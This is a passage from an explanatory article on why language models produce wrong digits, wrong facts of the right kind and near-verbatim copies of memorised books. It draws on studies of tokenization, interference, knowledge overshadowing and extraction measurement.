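Some errors seem to come from poor embeddings. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread 0, 4, 977 and 999. The model got 17.6 percent of additions involving these numbers wrong, compared with 2.6 percent in the main addition test. When the researchers adjusted the four embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the rate fell to 13.0 percent. The probe itself may be partly responsible for the misreading of 0, since *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that a probe for days and months failed only on the first item, even after the researchers reversed the list. Across the models that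 Kadlčík and colleagues analysed, the share of errors involving a misread number ranged from 0 to 41 percent, so most arithmetic errors must have other causes.

*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about which numbers models treat as similar. Six models rated the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Closeness in value, on a logarithmic scale, explained 61 percent of the variation in the ratings, edit distance explained 21 percent, and the two together explained 73 percent. Probes recovered both kinds of distance from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B.

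The mixture can lead to wrong choices. In one test, a model had to choose which of two test tubes, with a chemical at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with the more similar digits in 37 percent of such cases, and in 47 percent when the numbers had five digits. For GPT-4o, the rates were only 0.02 and 0.41 percent. These are errors of judgement rather than copying, but they show that a model can treat two numbers as similar because they share digits, even when their values are far apart.

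### Where the tokens end

The tokenizer also influences which digit goes wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. People group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, asked the models to add numbers of seven to nine digits. Putting commas in the numbers, which forces the tokenizer to group from the right, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent. Other separators worked about as well.

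When numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 failed mainly on sums whose answer had more digits than either number being added. For example, 8302080 + 3529456 is 11831536, which splits into the tokens 118, 315 and 36, so each token in the answer covers different decimal places from the tokens in the numbers being added. The model got about 8 percent of such sums right. Nearly all the wrong answers shared their first three digits with the right one because the model got the first token right, but the fourth digit, which starts the second token, was wrong. That digit was only slightly more likely to be off by one than by a larger amount.

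When numbers were written with commas, the model made 25 errors in 1,300 sums. In 24 of those errors, a digit was off by one, and it was always the last digit of a token. Such an error may change the total by a thousand or a million, but it changes the affected token by only 1. If the model treats each token as a quantity, a one-digit error can therefore also be a small error in value.

### Long addition

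In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on 10,000 additions of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits. The models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and two kinds of error explained most of the failures.

In a misalignment, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but if the first number moves one place to the left, the result is 5679006. The researchers counted an error as a misalignment if its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would happen by chance about 0.002 percent of the time. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For example, it might give 10 + 19 as 39. If wrong digits were random, about 2 percent would fit this description.

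Close carry errors and misalignments together accounted for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For most models, edit distances formed two clusters. Many answers with a small edit distance had a close carry error, and many with a large one had a misalignment. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, but most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments, so the one-digit pattern found in Llama 3 8B isn't typical of every model. A close carry error may also begin as a small error in value, since the model has treated a column total of 9 as 10 or the reverse.

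Tokenization also affects these errors. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models, which appear to use single-digit tokens, typically shifted it by one. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which meant the tokenizer left no shorter group at the end.

### Small inaccuracies that add up

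*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, ICML 2026) proposes a general explanation of how often models fail at such tasks. (Transformers are networks built around attention, and most language models are transformers.) At each step of an addition, a model needs to attend to only a few digits, but in this account it also attends slightly to irrelevant ones, which makes its hidden state slightly inaccurate. Because the text repeats the same few digits, these inaccuracies can push in the same direction, and their total then grows in proportion to the length of the task. The output step corrects small inaccuracies by choosing the nearest token, but once the total passes a threshold, it chooses a wrong one. This is the same noise as in the three-word example in the first section, except that here it grows with length.

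From these assumptions, they derive a formula for the probability that the whole answer is right:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, and q is the number of directions in which the hidden state can go wrong, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. The formula gives the probability that the squares of q random numbers, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, add up to less than q/(rc²).

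When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this formula, for r = 0.0001, with a model that has a fixed chance of error at every token. That chance is chosen so that the two agree at length 100.

| Length | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating inaccuracies | 100% | 98% | 63% | 22% |
| Independent errors | 89% | 80% | 63% | 40% |

Accumulating inaccuracies do almost no harm at first, then make performance collapse rapidly. Raju and Netrapalli found this pattern using about 200,000 prompts, covering three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) and eight tasks, including multiplication, reversing a list and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Their formula for this pattern fitted most combinations of task and model well, though it overestimated how well Flash reversed short lists.

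The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula did fit when their prompt prescribed a method. The misalignments that Bie and colleagues found in the same model might also contribute to the failure, since shifting a whole number is unlike a gradual build-up of noise.

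Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors in several models looked largely independent of one another, which seems to contradict the formula. But they tested only sums with exactly 15 close carries, most of similar length, so they couldn't have seen the error rate rise with length.

The good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation behind it. Raju and Netrapalli didn't measure the inaccuracies inside the models. If the inaccuracies were uncorrelated, the formula would contain c instead of c², and that version fits the data equally well. They prefer c² because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. Even with c², q is between 5 and 10 for binary addition, though each digit has only one wrong alternative.

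The formula also doesn't predict which wrong token the model will produce. It treats all directions of error alike, and the researchers scored each answer only as right or wrong. They did find that labelling each digit with its decimal place made Gemini 2.5 Flash much better at multiplication, as expected if the errors come from attention to the wrong digits.

### Dates, amounts and identifiers

Copying a number requires no carrying, so errors should be rarer than in addition. By the formula, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy falls to 50% at about 20 digits when adding and at about 66 items when reversing a list, a task close to copying. But when Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run programs, it sometimes calculated the right sum and then miscopied it.

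Individual examples often fit the one-digit pattern, like the single wrong letter in the random key. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, reports that GPT-Realtime-1.5 read the registration number 358607 as 35807, omitting the 6, and dropped the last digit of 3342331444. The second error may be a miscount of repeated digits, since the number ends in three 4s.

Similar-looking errors can have different causes. *SpeakPay* (2026) tested a speech recognition model on Nepali payments. In 25 of 60 recordings, the model got one number wrong, most often by adding or dropping zeros, as in 65000 for 650000. The paper attributes this to difficulty in telling spoken number words apart, which doesn't arise when copying text. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a model converting a page to text gave a score of 92 as 90. The neighbouring card had a score of 90, so the model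 probably took the number from the wrong place, although the error looks like a wrong digit or a small error in value.

The largest set of counts, by contrast, shows no sign that wrong numbers tend to differ from the right ones by a single digit. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to rebuild texts from the hidden states of Mamba models, which compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. On general text, the wrongly rebuilt numbers were about two characters long and their median edit distance from the originals was also 2, so typically no digit survived, as when 42 became 57. Two different two-digit numbers chosen at random also differ in both digits about 80 percent of the time, so this result is consistent with chance. However, Mamba is not a transformer, and these models were small.

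There is hardly any evidence that errors in recall from weights share digits with the truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that gave three wrong answers for the same date: "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". They differ so much that the model was probably guessing. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested whether wrong dates could mislead models about facts they seemed to know well. In 28 percent of the failures, the misleading date was more than one step away from the period when the fact was true. Most of the misleading dates were therefore close in time to that period, but dates can be close without sharing digits, and the study supplied these dates to the models.

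A model can also give the right year in the wrong calendar. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) asked models for birth years in the Japanese calendar, which counts years within an emperor's era. Models sometimes answered in the Western calendar despite seeing three examples in the requested format. For example, 1993 is the same year as Heisei 5, but the two share no digits.

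Recalled numbers can also share digits with the right ones by chance, so any count of shared digits needs a careful baseline. Models can invent a number of the right length, and some digits are more common than others. *Benford's Curse* (2025) traces some wrong numbers to the uneven frequency of digits in training data. In many collections of real figures, about 30 percent begin with 1 and less than 5 percent with 9. Two unrelated figures from such a collection have the same first digit about 17 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent if all first digits were equally common.

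## Wrong facts of the right kind

When a language model recalls a fact wrongly, the wrong answer is often another item of the same kind. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (June 2026), Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara classified 245 wrong answers that models gave on JTruthfulQA, a Japanese test of truthfulness. In many cases the model had replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister of Japan with another. They also classified 375 wrong numerical answers from HaluEval, a collection of model errors, and most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones.

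The researchers, from the newspaper publisher Nikkei, were mainly interested in human mistakes. Of 234 errors that Nikkei's newspapers had corrected, 57 involved a wrong name, such as Washington State for Oregon State, so people make this kind of error too. Another 49 involved a wrong Japanese character with the same sound as the right one, a number with too many or too few digits, or a wrong unit or period. Only one of the 620 model errors fell into any of these three groups. People choose wrong characters because they type Japanese by entering sounds and picking from the characters offered, so it makes sense that models rarely make this mistake.

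These results are weak evidence about recall. The HaluEval errors were induced on purpose, and a model asked for a believable wrong number will produce one of the right length. The JTruthfulQA errors arose naturally, but Iwamoto and colleagues don't report how many replaced a name with another of the same type. They also don't report how many would do so by chance, which matters because a question about a prime minister already calls for a prime minister's name.

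### How a model recalls a capital city

Suppose a model has to complete "Mongolia has the capital city of". *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the picture that has emerged from earlier research, which has roughly three steps:

1. The model gathers information about the subject, Mongolia, at the subject's last token. MLP layers, which process each position separately and alternate with attention, supply much of this information.
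2. Attention heads carry information about the relation, "has the capital city of", to the end of the prompt.
3. At the end of the prompt, the model retrieves the answer that fits both.

According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), recall can fail because the lower layers lack information about the subject or because attention in the higher layers extracts the wrong detail.

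The last step is less precise than it sounds. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied 106 prompts that Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, could complete correctly. A model's final hidden state is a sum of what its components have added. Apart from a rescaling step, a token's logit is therefore also a sum:

logit of token = sum over components of (component's output · token's output vector)

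This lets researchers calculate how much each attention head or MLP layer directly adds to each possible answer. They can also split a head's contribution among the prompt positions it came from.

Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of contribution to a model's answer. Subject heads attend to the subject and promote facts about it, sometimes irrelevant ones. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as various cities, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the end of the prompt also promote many answers of the right kind, without promoting the correct one above the others.

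The right answer scores highest because only it gets support from both sides. The table shows this with invented numbers, treating each word as a single token.

| Candidate | Support from the relation | Support from the subject | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulaanbaatar | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Beijing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Mongolian | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| piano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Beijing gets slightly more support from the relation because relation heads push some cities more than others, whatever the subject. If the support from the subject falls below 1, Beijing overtakes Ulaanbaatar. "Mongolian" can't overtake Ulaanbaatar as long as the relation adds anything, and "piano" has no support. This arrangement therefore favours a wrong answer of the right category when the model's information about the subject is weak.

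A model is also more likely to have a weak grasp of the subject than of the kind of answer required. It can learn what kind of answer "capital city" requires from sentences about any capital, but it learns about Mongolia only from sentences that mention Mongolia.

The runners-up in Pythia-2.8b mostly fit this account. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the model ranked France first, Belgium second and Paris third. Belgium is the right kind of answer for the wrong subject, while Paris is related to the right subject but is not a country. For Alan Turing's university, the model ranked Manchester first, followed by Cambridge and Edinburgh. But for the capital of England, the highest-ranked capital other than London on the researchers' list was Kuala Lumpur, in 36th place. The study covers only facts that the model recalled correctly, so it shows how the model ranked wrong answers below the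 right one, but not which wrong answers it gives when it fails. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

### An irrelevant sentence about a Honda

Another experiment, in *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), did produce wrong answers by putting an irrelevant sentence before factual questions. The model's answer for the original language of the film *A Secret* was French, but it became Japanese after a sentence saying that Honda produces the Honda Civic. The model seems to have combined the category the question required, a language, with the country the irrelevant sentence suggested.

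Across 106 million combinations of sentence and question, the added sentence changed 38.3 percent of Llama-3 8B's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 47.2 to 43.1 percent. Cheng and colleagues checked 500 candidate answers that the added sentence had moved into a model's top three from outside its top ten. Of these, 84.4 percent belonged to the right category, 81.6 percent reflected something in the added sentence, and 71.0 percent did both. If the two properties were independent, 68.9 percent would have both (0.844 × 0.816). The small difference fits the idea that separate parts of the model supply the category and the detail.

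The logit lens gave some evidence that the category appears before the specific answer. In one example, Llama-3's leading token was "languages" in most of layers 16 to 23, then "English", and "Japanese" at the last layer. The researchers also took 1,000 cases where the irrelevant sentence had determined the answer and blocked attention to that sentence at two layers. In 465 of them, the model switched to an answer that came from the question. Blocking attention at these layers lowered the average probability of the misleading answer by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for two random layers.

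Most of the answers changed the detail but stayed in the right category, which explains why wrong facts so often look plausible. This pattern doesn't explain why a model has too little support for the right detail when it answers an ordinary question with no misleading sentence before it.

### Three explanations

There are at least three possible reasons, and they predict different wrong answers.

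| Explanation | Has the model stored the right fact? | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Yes, but it overlaps with other facts | A fact about a subject that the model represents similarly |
| Overshadowing | Yes, but a better-known fact overrides it | A fact about something more common that shares part of the question |
| Guessing | No | A common answer to questions of this kind |

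Shuffling the wrong answers within a category, as described in the first section, could help separate guessing from interference. If interference causes the errors, a wrong capital should belong to a country similar in name, location or history to the one in the question more often than it does after shuffling. Both explanations can also apply at once, since a fact the model has learned weakly is easier to override.

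### Facts that share the same storage

A simple memory shows how interference works. It represents each subject as a vector and stores an answer with it. To answer a question, it takes the dot product of the subject's vector with each stored vector and adds up the support for each answer. If the stored vectors are all perpendicular, only the correct answer gets any support. But a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a model learns far more facts than that, so some of the vectors must overlap.

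Suppose the memory contains the birthplaces of three people:

- Anna Holt, vector (1, 0), born in Leeds
- Anne Holt, vector (0.8, 0.6), born in York
- Hannah Holt, vector (0.8, −0.6), born in York

For a query about Anna, Leeds scores 1, but Anne and Hannah each add 0.8 to York, for a total of 1.6. The memory therefore wrongly returns York, even though it has stored Anna's birthplace correctly. It returns the right answer for Anne and Hannah, with York at 1.28 and Leeds at 0.8.

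Training can correct such errors by adjusting the weights, but only if the model has enough capacity. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that if true facts are scattered at random among a vast number of plausible statements, a model with limited memory will tend to accept many false statements as facts. It also points out that attributing errors to compression doesn't explain what form they take. In the example, their form depends on which subjects the memory represents similarly.

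There is good evidence that facts share storage. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and then on biographies of new people. The new training quickly corrupted what the models had learned about the original people, and the researchers traced the damage to the MLP layers. This shows that learning one fact can damage another, but not that the wrong fact a model then gives is true of a similar person.

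The best figures on interference concern the output vectors. In *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models*, Peng, An and Shang (2025) asked Llama-3-8B for examples of 60 categories, such as scientists or black-and-white animals. They divided the model's vocabulary into 1,024 clusters of tokens with similar output vectors. Among the tokens ranked 11th to 100th as the start of an answer, they compared those in the same cluster as a top-ten token with those in other clusters. The table shows how often each kind of token led to a correct answer, for three of the twelve groups of categories.

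| Category | Same cluster as a top-ten token | Other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 50.6% | 64.2% |
| Astronomical objects | 49.2% | 71.8% |
| TV channels | 60.3% | 63.0% |

In all twelve groups, tokens from the same clusters as the top ten were right less often, although the model ranked them higher on average. Some wrong tokens therefore seem to score well only because their output vectors resemble those of right ones. This is one of the few studies to directly measure closeness inside the model.

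But the similarity often has nothing to do with meaning. One cluster contains the capital letters. When the model lists black and white animals, "P" gets a high score because it begins "Panda", and this also raises the score of "Q", which hardly ever begins a correct answer. Another contains "lunch", "lens", "lobby" and "laptop". Interference at this step could therefore produce a strange answer as easily as a plausible one. Peng and colleagues also found that training the model further on one correct token raised the probability of tokens in its cluster, rather than that of other correct answers. Their results don't show whether facts also interfere earlier, when the model retrieves information about a subject.

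### Memories that nobody stored

In the simple memory, every wrong answer was a true fact about somebody else. An associative memory, a network that completes partial or noisy patterns, can also return something nobody stored. It moves from the starting pattern to a nearby stable state, like the attractors in Hinton and Shallice's network. Researchers describe these states as the low points of a landscape whose height is called the energy.

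Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, studied a landscape in which each stored pattern has a limited reach:

energy at x = −(1/β) × log(ε + sum over stored patterns of max(0, 1 − (β/2) × squared distance from x to the pattern))

The reach is √(2/β), where β is a constant, and ε is a very small number that keeps the logarithm finite. Where the reaches of several patterns overlap, a new low point can form at the average of those patterns.

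The simplest case has two stored patterns, at 0 and 1 on a line. What the memory returns depends on the reach:

| Reach | Low points |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.8 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 only |

With a reach of 0.8, both true memories remain, but any starting point between 0.2 and 0.8 leads to the false memory at 0.5. The false memory has a lower energy than the true ones because the sum in the formula is about 1.22 at 0.5, where both patterns contribute, and 1 at each stored pattern.

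This differs from the false memories long known in older networks, which appear when a network is given more patterns than it can hold. Here two patterns are enough, and the network can still recall both perfectly. In one test, Hoover and colleagues stored compressed versions of 40 photographs. The network could return all 40, as well as new images that looked plausible but were often blurry.

An appendix to the paper compares these new memories to hallucinations in language models. This is only an analogy, since the experiments used artificial data and images, but it is appealing because the false memories lie among true ones and the network returns both in the same way. The paper also proves that with the more common form of energy, which corresponds to the softmax attention in language models, new low points appear only when the original memories stop being exact. This proof doesn't rule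 out the comparison, because language models seem to keep much of their factual knowledge in MLP layers, but nobody has shown that those layers form the kind of energy landscape the paper describes.

Another problem with averages is that two photographs can be averaged into another image, but Leeds and York can't be averaged into another city. A language model would have to turn the blended hidden state into a token, and the highest-scoring token might be Leeds, York or some third place. This case would be more like the seahorse emoji, where the hidden state may have represented something for which the model had no token.

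### When a well-known fact overrides a rarer one

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The model named both Yi Tay, the correct author, and Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws. The words "scaling laws" seem to have influenced the answer more than the rest of the title.

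A year earlier, the same group had introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). To measure the effect, they fine-tuned five models on invented facts. In one task, the training examples all asked where an event had happened, with 10 to 100 examples of a popular answer for each example of a rare one. The researchers then asked about the events with rare answers and counted how often the model gave the popular one. They divided this by how often it gave the popular answer when that was correct. The table shows the rates for two of the models.

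| Popular examples for each rare one | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, places | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, dates | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Pythia-410m, places | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

The training data contained no contradictions, so the errors must come from how the models learned and not from false statements in the data.

In the 2025 paper, the group proposed that this error rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of the imbalance. This relationship fits Llama-2-7B on places well, with each doubling of the imbalance adding about 7 percentage points, and it predicts error rates of 60.4 percent at 25 to 1 and 67.4 percent at 50 to 1. It fits the other two rows less well, because their rates rise slowly at first and then faster. It also can't hold at every imbalance, since above about 1,300 to 1 it would predict a rate over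 100 percent for Llama-2-7B.

Both papers report that larger models make more of these errors. The evidence is mixed, because the largest and smallest models in the 2024 study belong to different families. Within the Pythia family, on artificial data, the average rate rose only from 77.3 percent for the smallest model to 82.1 percent for a model over 17 times its size.

Under the law, the error rate also grows as the distinctive part of a question becomes shorter relative to the rest. For example, GPT-4o correctly answered that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive. When the question listed the rest of the box's contents at length, the model gave 50 percent, the usual answer for the original thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive.

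These results could also be explained by guessing. If a model hasn't learned the rare fact at all, the popular answer is the sensible guess, and a stronger imbalance makes it more sensible. One of the group's examples has this problem. When they asked the open model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, it included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. By the researchers' count, its training data mentioned male AI scientists 431 times and female ones never, in which case there was no rarer fact to override. (The count can't be quite right, since the model also named Fei-Fei Li.)

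The best evidence that the rare facts were stored comes from an attempt to recover them. The method runs the model on the full question and again with the overlooked words hidden, then compares the two:

new score of a token = log p(token given the full question) − log p(token given the shortened question)

The method penalises answers that are popular regardless of the overlooked words, which removes most of their advantage. With Llama-2-7b-chat, it raised accuracy from 41.4 to 65.0 percent on questions about dates and from 20.8 to 46.8 percent on artificial facts made of random tokens. The method adds no new information, so the model must have learned something about many of the rare facts that its ordinary answers didn't show. Luck would explain few of the correct answers on the random-token facts, because whatever answer came second to the popular one would rarely be right by chance.

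### Guessing when nothing is stored

A model may also have no information about a subject beyond what the question contains. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows this in a very small model that was learning facts about 16 subjects and four relations. At first, the model gave every answer in the vocabulary about the same probability. It then learned which eight answers were possible for each relation and spread its probability evenly among them, whatever the subject. It learned the individual facts only after that. In the middle stage, an answer drawn at random from the model's probabilities would be wrong seven times out of eight but always of the right kind. A second model, with softmax attention, went through a similar stage, which the paper labels "hallucination".

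Zucchet and colleagues found the same order in a more realistic model with 44 million weights. The model learned the birthplace, employer and other details of invented people from short biographies. To find out when it began to learn about individuals, the researchers calculated how well a model could do if it had learned only how common each answer was. The model quickly reached this level, then stayed there for a long time before improving. The time it stayed there grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this period, its errors would have been plausible birthplaces and employers that carried no information about the person.

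A model that is guessing should spread its probability over many answers, as it did at this stage. But once the model began to learn about individuals, it also became overconfident about people who weren't in its training data, which doesn't fit sensible guessing. This overconfidence may be a form of interference, in which a new name is similar enough to a familiar one to retrieve the familiar person's details, as could happen in the memory of the three Holts. Zucchet and colleagues didn't test whether the wrong details belonged to people with similar names.

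Large models also seem to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that three popular models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. The paper argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala that a model whose probabilities match how often it is right must still hallucinate at some minimum rate on certain kinds of fact.

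### Errors that rephrasing corrects

Rephrasing a question might help a model that has stored a fact but failed to retrieve it, but it shouldn't help a model that is guessing, except by luck. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (October 2026) used this idea to sort the errors of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on general knowledge questions. They asked each question in many equivalent ways, with different instructions and settings but no added hints. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation.

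With ten rephrasings, the results were:

| Result | Model told only to answer | Model also invited to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Some version gives the right answer | 62% | 64% |
| All versions wrong, at least one expresses doubt | 2% | 32% |
| All versions wrong, none expresses doubt | 36% | 4% |

The model appeared to have stored the right fact in nearly two thirds of cases, which would favour interference or overshadowing over guessing, but some of its right answers may have been lucky guesses. A model guessing among 20 equally likely candidates of the right kind would hit the right one at least once in ten independent attempts 40 percent of the time, and in thirty attempts 79 percent of the time. Right answers were rare for the typical question in this group, at about 17 percent of the rephrasings for Gemma and about 13 percent for Llama.

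Two other results are evidence against luck as the main explanation. If the right answers were mostly lucky, more rephrasings should keep producing new ones, but the labels mostly stopped changing after about ten. Kim and colleagues also tested seven existing methods that detect errors from signs of the model's uncertainty, using only the original question. When these methods flagged an error and revised the answer, they corrected 29.5 percent of the errors that rephrasing could correct but only 3.9 percent of the persistent ones. The 29.5 percent is higher than the 13 to 17 percent that another random attempt would typically correct. A better test could be whether the right answer appears more often across the rephrasings than other answers of the same kind, as it should if the model has stored the fact.

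The persistent errors are easier to interpret as guesses, since most of them disappeared when the model was allowed to say "I don't know". The test is lenient, because a single expression of doubt among all the versions was enough for an error to count as gone. Still, the result suggests that the model had some sign that its information was poor and gave a plausible answer because the instructions required one.

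But a persistent error doesn't prove that the fact is missing, because another rephrasing might still retrieve it. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of persistent errors as an upper limit on how many facts the model can't access. A persistent error also isn't necessarily a guess. Some of the 4 percent that remained when the model could decline to answer may be false facts that it learned in training, just as many models seem to have learned that there is a seahorse emoji.

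## Memorised books reproduced almost word for word

A model that recalls a whole passage from its weights can get hundreds of words right and a few wrong. Researchers say a model has memorised a training text if it has stored enough of the wording to make that text unusually probable. Extraction means getting the model to output the text. Researchers study both mainly because the text may be private or copyrighted.

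### Why researchers stopped requiring exact matches

The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50. Most studies have counted only exact matches, so a passage with a single wrong comma counted as not memorised. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, argued that this definition of memorisation is too narrow. When they repeated an earlier experiment with a looser definition, they found up to twice as many memorised passages.

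Suppose the original sentence is "The lamp went out, and the keeper climbed the stairs again." The model writes "The lamp went out; and the keeper climbed the steps again." It has replaced a comma with a semicolon and "stairs" with "steps".

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 |
| Edit distance, counting words and punctuation marks | 2 (out of 13) |
| Edit distance, counting characters | 4 |
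| BLEU | 0.53 |

BLEU, a score from machine translation, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also appear in the original. Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as memorised if it scored above 0.75. The lamp sentence scores below that because two changes break seven of its ten runs of four. In a 50-word passage, two changes would leave a score of about 0.89, and about five changes, spread out, would be needed to bring it below 0.75. The researchers chose this threshold by looking at examples and warned that it could miss memorised passages and wrongly flag others.

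### Matching a whole book

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested how much of 13 books they could recover from four commercial models of 2025. An output that long may skip, repeat or add passages, so they wrote a program that looks for long stretches of matching text:

1. It finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output, starting with the longest.
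2. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than 2 words separate them in either text, then discards anything shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining pieces across gaps of up to 10 words, then discards anything shorter than 100 words.

The gap must also be about the same length in both texts. For example, an output might match the book for 45 words, change one word, match for 12, change eight, and match for another 60. The program first joins the 45 and the 12, then adds the 60. It never counts changed words, so this passage has 117 matching words. If the longer gap had been 12 words instead of eight, neither piece would have reached 100 words and the program would have counted nothing.

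The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in matching words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures are not a ranking of the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and most experiments with other books recovered 10 percent or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None could continue even its opening.

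Changed words don't count as reproduced, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet altered or left out at most 4.2 percent of the words in *Harry Potter*. It reproduced 97.5 percent of *The Great Gatsby*, but repeated long passages in its copy.

The program recovered nothing from GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones*, although that version had the same characters and events as the novel. Where the novel has a shadow emerge "from the dark of the wood", GPT-4.1 had one emerge "from the trees". The meaning is close, but Ahmed and colleagues don't count this as extraction because a model that knew the story only from summaries and reviews might write something similar.

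### How much exact matching misses

A single output can understate what a model has memorised, because the software usually picks tokens at random and might reproduce a passage on one try but not another. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the probability that a model will reproduce a passage exactly or with at most five token edits. They count the passage as extractable if this probability is at least 1 in 1,000.

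Adding the probabilities of all such near copies is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from a 50-token passage in at most two tokens. The method therefore builds continuations token by token, keeping only the 20 most probable at each step before the last. It then adds the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. This total is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped other near copies.

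Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 percent chance of reproducing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly and a 14.8 percent chance of producing one slightly different version. A test that always took the most probable token would have produced the different version and recorded a failure. But the original and its near copies together had a probability of at least 71.6 percent.

The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Using a search, they could extract 1.42 percent of the passages exactly, and 2.57 percent when near copies counted. The search overlooks some copies, including exact ones, and a direct calculation put the exact figure at 1.61 percent. Exact matching therefore missed at least 37 percent of the extractable passages.

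Of the 4,324 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that were extractable from Llama 2 70B, 1,606 were extractable only as near copies. The passages overlap heavily, so these are not 1,606 separate parts of the book. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had no measured probability. The software drew only from the 40 highest-scoring tokens at each step, so a single token outside those 40 made an exact copy impossible.

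Near copies often seem to be a weaker form of the same memory that produces exact copies. Llama 2 7B could produce 76 *Gatsby* passages only as near copies. The larger Llama 2 13B could produce 31 of these (41 percent) exactly, compared with about 2.5 percent of all passages in the book.

### How punctuation inflates the distance

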